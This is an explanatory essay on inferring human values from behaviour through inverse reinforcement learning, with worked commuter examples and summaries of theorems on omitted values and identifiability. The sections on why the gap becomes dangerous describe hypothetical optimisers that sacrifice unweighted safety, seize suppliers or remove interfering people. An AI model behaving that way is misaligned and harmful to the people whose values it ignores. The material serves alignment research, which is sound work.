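# Inferring Human Values from Behaviour When Some Values Are Never Tested

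## How a machine infers what people value from what they do

In value learning, a machine works out what people care about from evidence, so that a programmer does not have to specify it all in advance. Much of the research uses behaviour as evidence. Someone who pays extra to avoid a queue reveals something about how much they value their time, and a machine can estimate how much from a record of enough such choices. Economists have reasoned this way about consumers for decades. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

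Writing values down directly is hard. Jordan Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, uses the example of a self-driving car. The programmer would have to list everything a good driver does and assign a number to how much each item matters, including exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. Most drivers could not produce those numbers, but they still drive fairly well, so perhaps a machine can infer the numbers from their driving.

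### The vocabulary

When a machine observes an office worker who buys lunch every day, the worker is the demonstrator and the machine is the learner. A demonstration is one recorded course of action, such as Tuesday's trip to the sandwich shop, which the learner treats as evidence of what the worker wants.

Her environment consists of the situations she can be in, the actions she can take and the consequences of each action. It does not include what she wants. In this example, she can buy lunch at a canteen for £4 after a 15-minute wait, or at a sandwich shop for £7 after a 5-minute wait. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each possible action. For example, her policy might be to go to the shop when it is dry and the canteen when it rains.

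A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is by the demonstrator's lights. Nobody pays her this reward. It is a way of keeping score of what she wants. To keep the score manageable, researchers usually build it out of features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome (here the price and the minutes of waiting), and weights, which fix how much one unit of each feature counts. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form, and it remains common. The reward of a course of action $a$ is the weighted sum of its features:

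$$R(a) = w_1 f_1(a) + w_2 f_2(a) + \dots + w_k f_k(a)$$

In the lunch example, each pound spent counts as −1 and each minute of waiting as −$w$, so the canteen has a reward of −4 − 15$w$ and the shop −7 − 5$w$. The learner is given the prices and waiting times and has to infer $w$, the number of pounds a minute of her time is worth to her.

### Working backwards from choices

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. A chess program, for example, gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and learns to play from those rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

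Behaviour alone is not enough for this. The learner also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator gets from wants to choices, and the simplest candidate is that she is perfectly rational and always takes the best option:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a R(a)$$

When consequences unfold over time, she maximises the total reward she can expect from taking an action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Researchers write this as $Q^*(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. Lunch is a one-step choice, so $R(a)$ is enough.

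Under this rule, the learner can infer something from a single trip to the shop. She prefers the shop only if −7 − 5$w$ is at least −4 − 15$w$, which means that $w$ is at least 0.30, so a minute of her time is worth at least 30p to her. The learner cannot tell how much more it is worth. Ng and Russell call this common problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. The set includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every action is optimal under it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) still starts from this "feasible set" of rewards.

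Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour look as superior to its alternatives as possible. They offered it as a heuristic, and the lunch example shows why. The shop's lead over the canteen is 10$w$ − 3, so the criterion alone would push $w$ up to whatever ceiling the designer had set, giving a definite answer without adding any evidence about the office worker.

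Assuming perfect rationality also gives unreliable estimates when people are inconsistent, as they ordinarily are. Suppose that on Wednesday, with the same prices and queues, she absent-mindedly goes to the canteen. Now $w$ must be both at least and at most 0.30, so the learner infers from this one lapse that she values a minute at exactly 30p and is indifferent between the two places.

Most later work therefore assumes noisily rational choice: she picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward.

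$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a'))}$$

The sum runs over all her options. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the formula approaches the perfectly rational rule. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula with $Q^*$ in place of $R$, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the standard model. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a closely related formula by considering all the ways of behaving that match the demonstrator's features on average and choosing the one that assumes the least beyond the data. According to Rawat and Rust, their model predicted nearly 80% of the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in trips held back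 for testing.

The noise can be interpreted in two ways. In much of the machine-learning work it stands for error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, treats it as an inability to optimise the true reward. Economists usually suppose that the demonstrator chooses without error but has reasons the observer cannot see, perhaps that a friend was eating in the canteen on Wednesday. Rawat and Rust show that if those hidden reasons follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-like, the economists' model gives exactly the same choice probabilities. So the formula fits equally well whether Wednesday's lunch was a mistake or reflected something she cares about that the learner has no feature for.

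### One update, in numbers

Ramachandran and Amir's other contribution was to stop asking for a single best reward function. Their learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before it sees any evidence, and revises it into a posterior, the probabilities after seeing the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the revision:

$$P(w \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid w)\, P(w)$$

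Suppose the learner considers only two values of $w$, 10p a minute and 50p a minute, and gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% respectively. $\beta$ is 1. The office worker goes to the sandwich shop.

| Value of a minute | Reward of canteen | Reward of shop | Chance she picks the shop | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £0.10 | −5.5 | −7.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| £0.50 | −11.5 | −9.5 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

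The last column comes from multiplying each prior by the chance beside it, which gives 0.084 and 0.264, and dividing each result by their sum. After one sandwich, the learner's confidence that she puts a high value on her time has risen from 30% to 76%. A second trip to the shop would raise it to 96%. If her second trip were to the canteen instead, it would return to exactly 30%, which is a far more sensible response to mixed evidence than settling on exactly 30p.

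The strength of the update depends on $\beta$. If the learner had assumed that the person chose less reliably, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the first sandwich would have moved it only to 54%. The update also depends on the two weights predicting different behaviour. If both had given the shop the same probability, the posterior would have equalled the prior.

Real problems have far more than two candidate reward functions, too many for anyone to add up all their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir used a sampling method that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates at a time. They tested it in randomly generated environments with between 10 and 1,000 situations, using simulated demonstrators whose true rewards they knew, and their method came closer to those rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Nobody can check results this way with human demonstrators, because their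 true rewards are unknown. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a learner that must act on an uncertain posterior does best, on average, by acting on the mean reward. After the first sandwich the mean value of a minute is about 40p, so a machine ordering her lunch should pay up to 40p to save her a minute.

### Copying what someone does, or learning why

The machine could order lunch more directly by copying what she does. Researchers call this imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner fits a policy directly to pairs of situations and actions. This takes little computation and doesn't assume that the demonstrator chooses well. In the lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown describes imitation as answering "How?" and IRL as answering "Why?"

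If the sandwich shop raises its price to £12, a learner that has copied "go to the shop" keeps going there. A learner with a posterior over $w$ recalculates and switches to the canteen, which is now better at both 10p and 50p a minute. Ramachandran and Amir give this as a main reason for inferring the reward, since the learner can then compute a new policy when the environment changes.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, published by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018. The experimenters disabled two of the robot's legs after training. A robot trained to match the demonstrations failed completely, while one trained on a reward inferred from demonstrations developed a crawling gait that appeared in none of them but achieved the same goal.

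Copying has a second weakness, even when the environment doesn't change. A small mistake puts the machine in a situation slightly different from any in its examples, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the task.

Economists want the reward for much the same purpose, to predict what people will do under conditions nobody has tried. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little, so there was no record of how Danes behave under a lower one. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 study, co-written by Rust, that inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other tax rates. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off.

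The advantage exists only if the learner has found the right reward, or one close enough to it. Rawat and Rust warn that a car whose designers inferred its reward from city driving may do well in the city but fail on country roads, if the inferred reward confuses what drivers want with how city traffic happens to move. Good performance in the original setting doesn't prove that the reward is right, either. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their learner will perform close to the demonstrator's level, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward, but the learner may never recover that reward. This is fine for flying a helicopter, but worrying when the aim is to find out what people value.

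### Where machines learn this way now

The largest published application, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is in route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023) inferred from recorded trips how travellers trade off time, distance, road type and other factors. They report a 16–24% relative improvement in route accuracy. For drivers worldwide, the route their model proposed exactly matched the one the driver took in 49.6% of cases, against 42.8% for the best hand-designed scoring. They learned a reward instead of a policy because Google can score every stretch of road once, store the scores and run a fast search for any start and destination, whereas it would have to run a learned policy again at every turn of every request.

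In self-driving research, engineers use IRL to predict how other road users will move and to steer the car itself. They also mix methods, and one team that Rawat and Rust cite had 38% fewer safety failures when it combined imitation with reinforcement learning than when it used imitation alone. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on imitation from a few examples, has the robot infer a short program that describes what the demonstrator was trying to do, including the order of the steps and the constraints on them. Developers of language-model assistants typically begin with something closer to plain copying, training the model on example replies written by people or, often now, by other models.

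Besides giving demonstrations, people can say which of two outcomes is better, and developers of assistants rely heavily on such comparisons after the first stage of training. Comparisons can teach a machine things that no demonstrator showed it. In a driving game from Brown's slides, the learner received 12 demonstrations ranked from worst to best and inferred a reward that explained the ranking. It scored 520 points, while the best demonstration scored 84. Some developers also write principles in plain language and train the model to judge its own answers by them.

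Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) combine several of these approaches in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a person's value system as a set of weights on named values, and they learn the weights from demonstrations and comparisons. They test this in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They also review research that estimates such weights from texts and from conversations with the people concerned.

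Behaviour is still especially attractive among these sources, because people produce it anyway and give something up in doing so. The office worker pays £3 to save ten minutes whether or not anyone is asking about her values. But she presumably also cares that her lunch does not poison her, and if both kitchens are equally clean, her choice between them does not test that value. Behaviour may therefore not reveal everything that people care about.

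## Why demonstrations are silent about a value that is never tested

Commuters in a town can travel to work by train or bus. The train takes 20 minutes and costs \$7, and the bus takes 30 minutes and costs \$4. Both carry a 1 in 10 million risk of death per journey. A machine has a long record of each commuter's choices and must learn from it what they want, so that it can later plan journeys for them. They care about their time and money, and presumably much more about arriving alive. But safety is a background value here, meaning that people care about it but its level is the same in every situation the demonstrations cover.

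The learner scores each journey in dollars, subtracting $w_t$ for each minute of travel and $w_d\,p$ for a probability of death $p$. So $w_d$ is how many dollars a commuter would give up per death avoided. A commuter with a $w_d$ of 10 million would pay \$1 to remove a 1 in 10 million risk of death.

$$R(\text{train}) = -7 - 20w_t - 10^{-7}w_d$$

$$R(\text{bus}) = -4 - 30w_t - 10^{-7}w_d$$

### How the risk cancels

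Under noisily rational choice, the probability that a commuter takes the train is

$$P(\text{train}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{train})}}{e^{\beta R(\text{train})} + e^{\beta R(\text{bus})}}$$

The risk term contributes the same factor, $e^{-\beta 10^{-7} w_d}$, to the numerator and to both parts of the denominator. Dividing it out leaves

$$P(\text{train}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(10w_t - 3)}}$$

The ten minutes saved and the three dollars spent are still there, but $w_d$ has gone. With $\beta$ at 1 and a minute worth 50 cents, the numbers come out like this:

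| Value per death avoided | Reward of train | Reward of bus | Chance of taking the train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| \$0 | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0.88 |
| \$1 million | −17.10 | −19.10 | 0.88 |
| \$10 million | −18.00 | −20.00 | 0.88 |
| \$1 billion | −117.00 | −119.00 | 0.88 |

When no choice in the record affects the risk of death, someone who is indifferent to dying behaves the same way as someone who values her life at a billion dollars. If 88% of the recorded journeys are by train, the learner can infer that a minute is worth about 50 cents to the traveller, and a longer record makes that estimate more precise. A longer record doesn't help the learner estimate the weight on survival, because the probability of the choices depends only on $w_t$, the weight on time.

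If the prior treats the two weights as independent, the posterior on $w_d$ equals the prior, however many journeys the learner observes. A designer could instead build a link into the prior, for instance that people who pay to save time also tend to pay for safety. Learning about $w_t$ would then shift the learner's beliefs about $w_d$, but only because of the link the designer assumed.

Suppose a company opens a new service that takes 10 minutes, costs \$7 and carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per trip. A learner that values a minute at 50 cents and gives risk zero weight scores the new service at −12, the train at −17 and the bus at −19, so it books the new service. A commuter who rode it 500 times a year would have about a 5% chance of dying in that year.

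An algorithm that starts every weight at zero and changes a weight only when that improves the fit will leave $w_d$ at zero, because every value of $w_d$ fits the record equally well. A Bayesian learner can start elsewhere, but its estimate of $w_d$ depends just as heavily on the starting point. The new service saves ten minutes over the train, which is worth \$5, so the added risk outweighs the saving only for someone whose $w_d$ is above about \$50,000. A learner that acts on its mean estimate, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, will therefore refuse the service if the mean of its prior is above that figure and book it if the mean is below, however many years of commuting data it has.

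### The general result

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, prove that the cancellation has nothing to do with trains. Their Proposition 1 concerns any reward that is a weighted sum of features. If someone adds the same constant vector $\phi_0$ to the features of every available course of action, the posterior over the weights does not change. The reason is the one above, written for any number of features:

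$$e^{\beta w \cdot (\phi(a) + \phi_0)} = e^{\beta w \cdot \phi_0}\, e^{\beta w \cdot \phi(a)}$$

The first factor on the right does not depend on the action $a$, so it appears in every term and cancels. "Inverse Reward Design" proves this both for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and for its own method, which treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer meant. Its running example is a robot whose training maps contain no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour on those maps.

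In the transport example, $\phi_0$ adds 1 in 10 million to the risk and nothing to the price or the time. The same choices would therefore give the learner the same posterior if both services were perfectly safe, or if both killed one passenger in ten. This cancellation holds only across the options that the commuter is modelled as choosing between. If one passenger in ten died, people would stay at home, which would be very informative, but staying at home is not an option in this record.

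The cancellation also depends on the risk being constant per journey. If it were constant per minute, the 30-minute bus would be 50% more dangerous than the 20-minute train, and the risk term would not cancel. But every extra minute would then add both tedium and danger, so the learner could infer how much the commuter dislikes an extra minute overall, but not how much of that dislike is fear of dying.

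### Constant, avoided or invisible

A value can go untested because its feature never varies, because the feature varies but the demonstrator always avoids the bad level, or because the learner has no feature for it. These three cases leave the learner with different amounts of information.

Take avoidance. Suppose a private van covers the bus route in the same 30 minutes and charges \$1, so it saves \$3 on the bus fare, but it adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk of death. The commuter knows this and never takes it. If she is perfectly rational, the \$3 cannot be worth more to her than the added risk:

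$$3 \le 10^{-5}\, w_d \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_d \ge 300{,}000$$

She values avoiding her own death at \$300,000 or more. We can't infer an upper limit from her choice, because someone who valued it at \$1 million and someone who valued it at \$1 billion would both leave the van alone.

If her choices are noisy, her refusals set only a soft lower limit on the value she puts on her life, and still no upper limit. With $\beta$ at 1, the chance that she refuses the van on a given morning is about 5% if she puts no value on her life, 50% at \$300,000, 95% at \$600,000 and 99.9% at \$1 million. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds of \$1 million over zero by about 21. Above \$1 million, the chance of refusal is almost constant, so even a thousand refusals in a row would multiply the odds of \$10 million over \$1 million by only about 2.5, and would barely change the odds between \$10 million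 and \$100 million. To get an upper limit, the learner would have to see her accept a risk. If she took a different van that saved \$3 for an added risk of 1 in 1 million, the learner could conclude that she valued her life at no more than about \$3 million.

Even a floor is very useful to the learner. At \$300,000 per death avoided, the 10-minute service's risk costs about \$30 and its speed is worth \$5, so the learner refuses it. But if the learner treats the floor as an estimate, it will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her whenever that saves her more than an hour. The more careful people are, the less their behaviour reveals about how far above \$300,000 they value avoiding death, because they avoid the options that would show it.

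A learner whose records contain only prices and times has no weight for risk, not even a wrong one. Its records show the commuter turning down \$3 morning after morning for no apparent reason, so it must attribute this to carelessness with money.

### Why the gap becomes dangerous

None of this does any harm while the machine chooses only between the train and the bus, which are equally safe. It can become harmful when the machine searches a wider range of options. Stuart Russell, who posed the IRL problem with Ng, warned of this in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge.org. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, he wrote, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what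 he asked for.

Making a journey safer usually means giving up something else, and a planner that gives safety no weight will sacrifice any amount of it for a gain in something it does count. The 10-minute service is ten minutes faster than the train and a thousand times as risky, so each tenfold rise in risk saves about 3.3 minutes. Suppose engineers could keep making that trade at the same fare, and that two planners both value time at 50 cents a minute. A planner that gives risk no weight would choose a 6.7-minute journey with a 1 in 1,000 risk over the 10-minute one, then a 3.3-minute journey with a 1 in 100 risk, and would stop only when there was no time left to save. A planner that also values each death avoided at \$10 million would choose a journey of about 20.5 minutes with a risk of 1 in 14 million, which is slightly slower and safer than the present train.

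Russell's remark assumes an optimiser that pushes something as far as it will go. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that his conclusion is less obvious when the target is an ordinary one. A machine that wants as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world's widget industry, whereas one that wants exactly 15 can build 15 widgets and leave everything else alone. The post then argues that even this is not safe in an uncertain world. If the machine loses points for the squared distance between the number of widgets $v$ and 15, its expected score is

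$$\mathbb{E}[-(v-15)^2] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v]-15)^2$$

Doing the job normally satisfies the second term. The first still rewards the machine for making the result unnaturally certain, for instance by building spare capacity, seizing control of its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. A journey planner with a target of exactly 20 minutes would have a similar reason to clear other trains off the line. How far it would go depends on how much control it can get and what it must give up to get it, so a modest target makes a machine with modest powers less dangerous.

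### A theorem about what gets left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model for proving when it is harmful to leave an attribute out of a machine's objective. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, each measured so that more is better. Her utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall. The machine receives a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. It then changes the world continuously until the proxy is as high as it can go.

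They first prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof takes two lines. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process could not yet have settled.

An attribute at its floor might be tolerable, depending on where the floor is. The second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad if the floor is low enough. Suppose that for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then for any $u$, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, there is some floor low enough that optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to $u$ or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that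 without compactness this guarantee does not hold for every proxy.

Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. One set of sufficient conditions relies on diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources must shrink towards zero. Utility and the constraint must also each be a sum of terms, one per attribute, and every attribute must use up resources at some minimum rate. Under these conditions, the machine keeps increasing an attribute that adds less and less utility per unit of resources, using resources taken from an attribute where each unit is worth at least as much as before.

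One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Only the first two go into the proxy that the system optimizes, because the other two, especially well-being, are hard to measure. In a simulation of this example, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes go into the proxy.

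The example is milder than the theorem. It requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising only the first two gives about 7.1 of each and nothing of the others, for a total of 14.1. If the site began with a good balance, this is a real loss, but it is limited because driving an attribute below zero under this constraint uses up resources instead of freeing them.

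Limits like this are also common outside the model. The theorem can guarantee arbitrarily bad results only where an omitted attribute can fall arbitrarily far, and a commuter's chance of survival cannot fall below zero. If a planner gives safety no weight, the most she can lose, by her own values, is whatever she loses by dying. The theorem is still useful because it predicts that the planner will trade away safety for the attributes it does weigh, and will keep doing so after the trade stops being worthwhile for her.

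Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then relax the setup in two ways. In one, the machine has to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, so any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the person. A planner under this rule could look for faster journeys, but only among those with a 1 in 10 million risk. It would have to hold constant things that nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is hard to do robustly.

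In the other approach, the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help if the machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, since the only safe course is then to switch it off at once. It does help if the machine is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only to improve the ones it counts. At each step, the person puts into the proxy the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resources, and if the step is small enough, her utility is certain to rise. Combining both approaches, with a different choice of attributes at each step, leads to the best possible state. But the person has to notice what is happening and react before the machine has moved too far. If a new transport service carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, a commuter could ride it for a whole year and have a 95% chance of noticing nothing wrong.

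### What later work has added

The theorem covers proxies that leave something out, but Neth argued that proxies can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses this criticism with a condition under which some of these proxies are catastrophic too, meaning that any sufficiently powerful optimiser pursuing them drives human value to its minimum. Giving death some weight is therefore not always enough to prevent catastrophe, which fits the case of the learner that treated \$300,000 as an estimate.

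In a simpler version of their model, the world has a finite number of states, and training guarantees only that the machine's values differ from people's in at most a certain share of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic value function can meet this guarantee when it allows disagreement about even one state. In their example, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. A machine that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 will cause the collision. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and a wrong value for one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If people regard many states as perfect, the guarantee can allow disagreement about more states before a catastrophic value function meets it.

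These results concern what can go undetected and leave open how often training would produce such a machine. The junction also shows why avoidance is useful evidence. If signallers could have caused the collision and never did, their record would weigh heavily against a learner ranking it highest, though it could not show how bad a collision is.

An inferred reward can also give weight to something that should have none. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxy rewards for things people want only as a means to something else. In its main example, even a small reward for the intermediate goal can make it optimal for the machine to stay there and never move on to the final goal. This mistake is easy to make when learning from demonstrations, because people regularly do things they don't value in themselves, such as going to the station every morning to catch a train.

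Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, begin by asking whether designers could easily avoid the situations the earlier theorem describes. They derive a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective that scores only outcomes must contain to be safe when a very capable machine pursues it. The bound is the product of two quantities. One grows with the number of bits needed to specify a single safe outcome. The other reflects how many safe outcomes the objective must cover, because nobody knows in advance which of them the machine will be able to bring about. For a machine that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

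The basic version of that bound makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns that one fatal crash is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and they argue that the requirement remains prohibitive, but the groups are still independent of one another. A learner with a weight on the risk of death is much better placed, because that one weight applies to every possible fatal journey. The bound is more worrying for values that do not reduce to a few features.

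In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and only a competent optimiser can cause a catastrophe. They also prove that even a little information about what people want can be enough to improve on an uninformed starting point, provided the machine optimises weakly enough and stays close to that starting point. A journey planner built this way would suggest trips close to the ones people already make. It would probably keep the commuters off the 10-minute service, but it would be just as slow to find them a new line that was both faster and safe.

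## The view that behaviour is enough if situations vary enough

A defender of learning from behaviour can accept the argument about the train and the bus and still think it proves little. If one were more dangerous, people who care about staying alive would choose differently from people who don't, and the learner could use that difference to estimate the weight people give to safety. On this view, the lack of evidence about safety is an ordinary shortage of data, and the remedy is to observe the same people in more varied situations.

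In economics, this approach goes back to Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), which proposed building the theory of demand on what people buy, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from it. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has shown which she prefers, and a consistent shopper won't later buy the rejected basket while she can still afford the one she chose. This became known as revealed preference. Philosophers and economists have a separate dispute about whether choices, even varied ones, reveal preferences.

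Stuart Russell takes a similar position about machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). One of his three principles for designing beneficial machines is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. He adds that it is probably meaningless to say a person has a preference if it affects no choice she makes or ever would make. A commuter's concern for her life passes this test, since she would refuse a dangerous service if offered one. But that choice is hypothetical, so it isn't in the record. A defender of this view has to show that a learner can observe such choices by arranging or waiting for the right situations.

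### A second environment

Suppose that every winter, ice on the line triples the train's risk of death to 3 in 10 million per journey, while the bus's risk stays at 1 in 10 million. Fares and times do not change, and the operators publish the risks. The risk term no longer cancels:

$$P(\text{train}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(10w_t - 3 - 2\times 10^{-7}w_d)}}$$

With $\beta$ at 1 and a minute worth 50 cents, people who behave identically in summer now behave differently in winter.

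| Value per death avoided | Chance of taking the train in summer | Chance of taking the train in winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| \$0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| \$1 million | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| \$10 million | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| \$20 million | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If a commuter takes the train on 88% of summer days and half of winter days, the learner has two equations for two unknowns. The summer equation is $10w_t - 3 = 2$, so she values a minute at 50 cents. The winter equation is $10w_t - 3 - 2\times 10^{-7}w_d = 0$, so she values avoiding her own death at \$10 million. With about 200 winter journeys, that estimate would be accurate to within roughly \$1.4 million.

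*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that what a learner can identify in an environment depends on the span of the feature differences between the demonstrator's available courses of action. In summer the only difference between the options is ten minutes against three dollars, while in winter they also differ in risk.

The calculation assumes that her weights are the same in both seasons, that she knows the published risks and responds to them in proportion, and that cold platforms don't separately discourage her from taking the train. It also assumes that the learner knows $\beta$. The theorems below make similar assumptions.

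### Letting the learner choose the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a learner could find out if it chose the environments itself. Some ambiguity would remain after any experiment, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, changes no choice in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and argue that it is harmless. A more serious problem, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment but not in the one where the learner has watched the agent.

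Their example is a maze in which an animal always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is mildly rewarding too, and the animal passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations, but the experimenter can move the walls. In a new maze, the animal prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which fixes y's reward relative to x's.

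If the learner can make any action lead anywhere, it can recover the whole reward function, up to the harmless ambiguity, in a number of experiments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the error it will tolerate. It first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. In each experiment, it pairs off the remaining candidates and lets the demonstrator move freely within each pair, which eliminates half of them. It finds the worst state the same way. Then, for every other state $s$, it offers a choice between staying in $s$ and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The learner raises $\alpha$ if the demonstrator gambles and lowers it if she stays. The $\alpha$ at which she is indifferent gives the reward of $s$ on a scale from the worst state to the best.

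The proof requires a perfectly rational demonstrator whose full policy the learner can see in every experiment. Amin and Singh concede that nobody has complete control over another's environment, so they also study a learner that must pick from a fixed list of environments. A greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteed to shrink the set of remaining reward functions the most does nearly as well as the best possible plan if it gets somewhat more experiments. They tested this on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 maze where the best square was worth 10. A learner restricted to one maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, even with the most favourable maze and settings they found.

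For the commuter, the worst state is death. A binary search starts in the middle, so the first gamble would give her an even chance of dying.

### Two environments can be enough

Noisy behaviour shows how much better one option is than another, whereas perfectly rational behaviour shows only which is best. A noisy agent chooses a slightly better option only slightly more often than the alternative, but chooses a much better one almost every time. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this information to prove a stronger result that requires far fewer environments.

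They start with what a single environment leaves open when actions have lasting consequences. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that this leads to situation $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, and $\lambda$ is the amount of noise, which is $1/\beta$. For any function $v$ whatever, the reward

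$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

explains the behaviour perfectly, and $v(s)$ is then the total value of being in situation $s$, including everything that follows. The behaviour places no restriction on $v$. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, and the choice probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free.

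The reward can take any value on whatever the demonstrator never does, and more data of the same kind doesn't change this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this freedom remains "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions.

Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of separating present from future rewards. Suppose a commuter chooses between staying at home, which is worth 0, and walking to the station, from which she goes on to work. If the station is worth $r_S$ to her and work is worth $r_W$ one step later, the log-odds that she sets out are $r_S + \gamma r_W$, with $\lambda$ at 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner might observe log-odds of 1.9. She may love stations and be indifferent to work, or the reverse. But suppose the learner also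 observes someone with the same rewards but less patience, at $\gamma = 0.5$, who sets out with log-odds of 1.5. Reducing $\gamma$ by 0.4 lowers the log-odds by 0.4, so $r_W$ is 1, and $r_S$ must be 1 too.

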